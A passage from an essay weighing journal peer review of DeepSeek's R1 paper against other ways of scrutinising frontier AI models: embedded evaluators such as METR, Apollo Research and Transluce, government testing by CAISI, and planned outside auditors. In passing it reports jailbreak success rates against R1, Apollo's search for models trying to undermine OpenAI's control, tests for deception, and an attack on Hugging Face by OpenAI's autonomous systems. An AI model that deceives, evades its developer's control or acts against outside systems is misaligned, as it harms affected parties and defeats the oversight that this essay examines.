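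The best reply to Kambhampati is that the reasoning text clearly helps R1 solve problems. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, which usually answers without such extended reasoning, solved 24.7%. Letting GPT-4o try each problem 16 times and taking its most common answer barely helped, even though it wrote more in total than R1. So the benefit does not come from the amount of text alone. Guo and colleagues attribute it to R1's ability to build on earlier attempts and correct them.

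Kambhampati can accept all of this, because he grants that the extra text may help the model. But he doubts that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. High scores cannot settle that question. A more direct experiment would be to change a step partway through R1's reasoning and see whether the final answer changed. If the answer usually stayed the same, the written steps could not have produced it. Anyone with enough computing power could try this, because the weights are public.

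## Whether journal review suits frontier models, and what else could do the job

*Nature* published the reviewed R1 paper eight months after DeepSeek released the model and seven months after it submitted the manuscript. On 28 May 2025, while the paper was still under review, DeepSeek released an updated R1, so the published version describes a model that the company had already replaced. Readers of the free preprint waited longer for the revised text, which DeepSeek did not post there until 4 January 2026.

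### Is seven months too slow?

Leading models now replace one another in less time than R1's review took. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 were both in the news in late April 2026, when the weekly newsletter Transformer covered them in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. *Scheming research*, a list of work by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dates GPT-5.6 to 9 July, about eleven weeks later. At that pace, OpenAI would release two more models during a review as long as R1's. DeepSeek itself put V4 three to six months behind the leading models, less time than passed between the R1 paper's submission and publication.

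Defenders of review can reply that a careful account of a method stays useful long after the model is out of date. Huan Sun of Ohio State told Scientific American that almost all of the year's reinforcement learning work on language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. But Sun was speaking in September 2025, about work that researchers had done before the reviewed paper came out. They had learned the method from the January preprint and tried it themselves.

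The delay matters more for safety. A company that built a service on R1 in February 2025 had to wait until September for DeepSeek's jailbreak results, and by then DeepSeek could not take back the copies people had downloaded.

A journal could avoid some of these problems by refereeing a developer's testing methods once, before a release, and leaving the developer to apply them to each new model. Safety results would then be ready on the day of release. The developer would still run the tests itself, though, and attackers would have time to find prompts that the approved tests did not cover.

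### Why few companies have followed

There is little sign that *Nature*'s invitation has changed how the largest companies announce their general models. Anthropic was still issuing system cards a year later. ModelBest, a Beijing company, published its MiniCPM-V models in *Nature Communications*, but it did so in July 2025, before the R1 paper, and had designed the models to be small enough for phones.

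Google does send work to journals, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain why Gemini itself has not appeared in one. LabCritics' *Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist Graduates from Research Demo to Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind presented Co-Scientist, a system of cooperating AI agents that propose scientific hypotheses, in *Nature* in May 2026, more than a year after first showing it. Co-Scientist runs on Gemini, Google's general model, but the paper is about the specialised system. Google had made a similar choice with Med-PaLM in 2023.

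Trade secrecy is a more likely reason. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The R1 paper contains a lot of compute and training information. DeepSeek also had less to lose by publishing than Anthropic would, since it had already released the model's weights and explained the method in a preprint.

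*Nature*'s editors are still right that a closed model can pass review, as PaLM did. The referees' most useful requests to DeepSeek were for evidence on contamination and for safety tests, and neither required the company to reveal how to build a rival model. A paper on a closed model might look much like a system card, except that its authors would have had to answer questions they did not choose. That would be an improvement, though perhaps not enough to persuade a company to go through review when it can publish its own card on release day.

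Choosing referees is another obstacle, because the people best qualified to question a paper on frontier training often work for a competitor or may soon do so. DeepSeek could accept the risk of competitors reading its manuscript because it wanted the method to spread. A company that wants to keep its method private has good reason to worry about who reads the manuscript, even when the journal requires confidentiality.

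### Are there enough referees?

The R1 paper had eight referees. If ten developers each submitted four models a year and every paper needed eight referees, journals would need 320 reviews a year. That is not many by the standards of computer science. In November 2026, STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, about twice the roughly 800 that recent editions received. Even at two reviews each, those papers need more than 3,000 reviews. STOC's programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and it now limits each author to five submissions.

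Frontier models would therefore add little to the total load, but they would compete for reviewers who are already busy. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, hopes that software can help. *Springer Nature and Google DeepMind collaborate to enhance the peer review experience* (2026) describes an AI assistant that the two companies were designing to help referees navigate a manuscript and notice parts that need closer attention. They were testing a prototype in October 2026. The assistant runs on Google's Gemini models within Springer Nature's secure system, which should keep manuscripts confidential. A rival of Google might still object to a Gemini model helping to assess its work.

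Such an assistant might well have noticed that R1's ethics statement did not match its jailbreak results. It would not have saved much of the seven months if most of that time went to DeepSeek's replies and new experiments, such as the safety tests. It also could not have checked the cost figures.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Checking a company's own records requires access to them. Anthropic says it has started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. It cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).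 Outside assessors with such continuing access are called embedded evaluators.

In its first report under this arrangement, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and no payment. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and training compute. R1's referees lacked that kind of compute data when they read DeepSeek's cost figures. METR published its report a week after finishing the work.

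METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Readers will find it hard to judge between these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

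METR could at least say that this had happened, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that catastrophic risk from its models had been low in mid-July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. R1's referees never had to judge whether DeepSeek had kept to a safety policy.

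These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions. METR also examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies held back nothing else important to its conclusions. So heavy redaction is not inevitable, but it becomes more likely as evaluators get closer to information that competitors want.

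Six weeks before the Anthropic report, Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers could then form their own views instead of trusting the evaluator's judgement. She adds that this would make it easier to tell good evaluators from bad ones, and harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She grants that redactions and limited staff make full openness impossible. Her standard is close to a journal's, and the Anthropic report fell well short of it.

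A harsher critic, Gyges (2026), doubts in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is independent enough. Gyges notes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to stand aside from an audit. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The objection about access is the hardest to answer. METR did contradict Anthropic over the warning threshold, which is some evidence of independence, but one mild disagreement does not show what would happen after a damaging one. A journal's editor depends much less on any one company's goodwill, though a company that dislikes the idea of review can choose not to submit.

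OpenAI promised something similar and has so far delivered less. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not "employee-level". Transluce's staff get six weeks, from early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can see the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about internal-only models. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full findings.

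Apollo Research has a broader task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

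Other researchers object to the limits on whom assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

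Even with restricted access, evaluators have one large advantage over a journal because they can examine a model before it is finished. OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that much outside testing still came too late. Its example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems in 2026. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests on the final version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on how staff monitor a model they already use inside the company. A journal that receives a manuscript after release can help people learn from such an incident but cannot prevent one.

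### Tests by governments and auditors

A government can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek's models and published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* at the end of September 2025, about two weeks after the R1 paper. The evaluation included R1-0528, the May update that the *Nature* paper does not cover. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

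The Department of Commerce also promotes American industry, so a reader might suspect it of choosing tests on which DeepSeek would look bad. That suspicion is less serious about the jailbreak results, because DeepSeek and CAISI both found that jailbreaks usually worked on R1 without a filter, even though they used different questions and different versions of the model. But CAISI, like the referees, could not check DeepSeek's claims about cost and data.

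| Scrutiny | What outsiders see | When | Who can redact or delay | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*'s review of R1 | Manuscript, supplement and DeepSeek's answers; public weights | After release, over seven months | DeepSeek chooses what to disclose; the editor decides on publication | Paper, supplement, referees' reports and replies |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, including training compute, and staff interviews | During development and internal use | Anthropic can redact but not veto | Main conclusions, some evidence and a list of important gaps |
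| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; some staff | Four months, during training and internal use | OpenAI can ask for redactions and must confirm some staff statements | Two planned reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, internal tests and past transcripts | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models | A report on released models |
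| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek | Open weights | After release | The US government | A report comparing models |

Outside auditors are due to join this list soon. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed with the White House to hire them by 31 December. The deadline strengthens a voluntary agreement from September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The word "evaluators" could cover arrangements that already exist. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says its four assessors fulfil its commitments under the Accord, though their access is much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

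The auditors' usefulness will depend on what they can see and publish, and on the standards they measure the companies against. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. DeepSeek is not one of the six companies, so the agreement does not give auditors access to its records.
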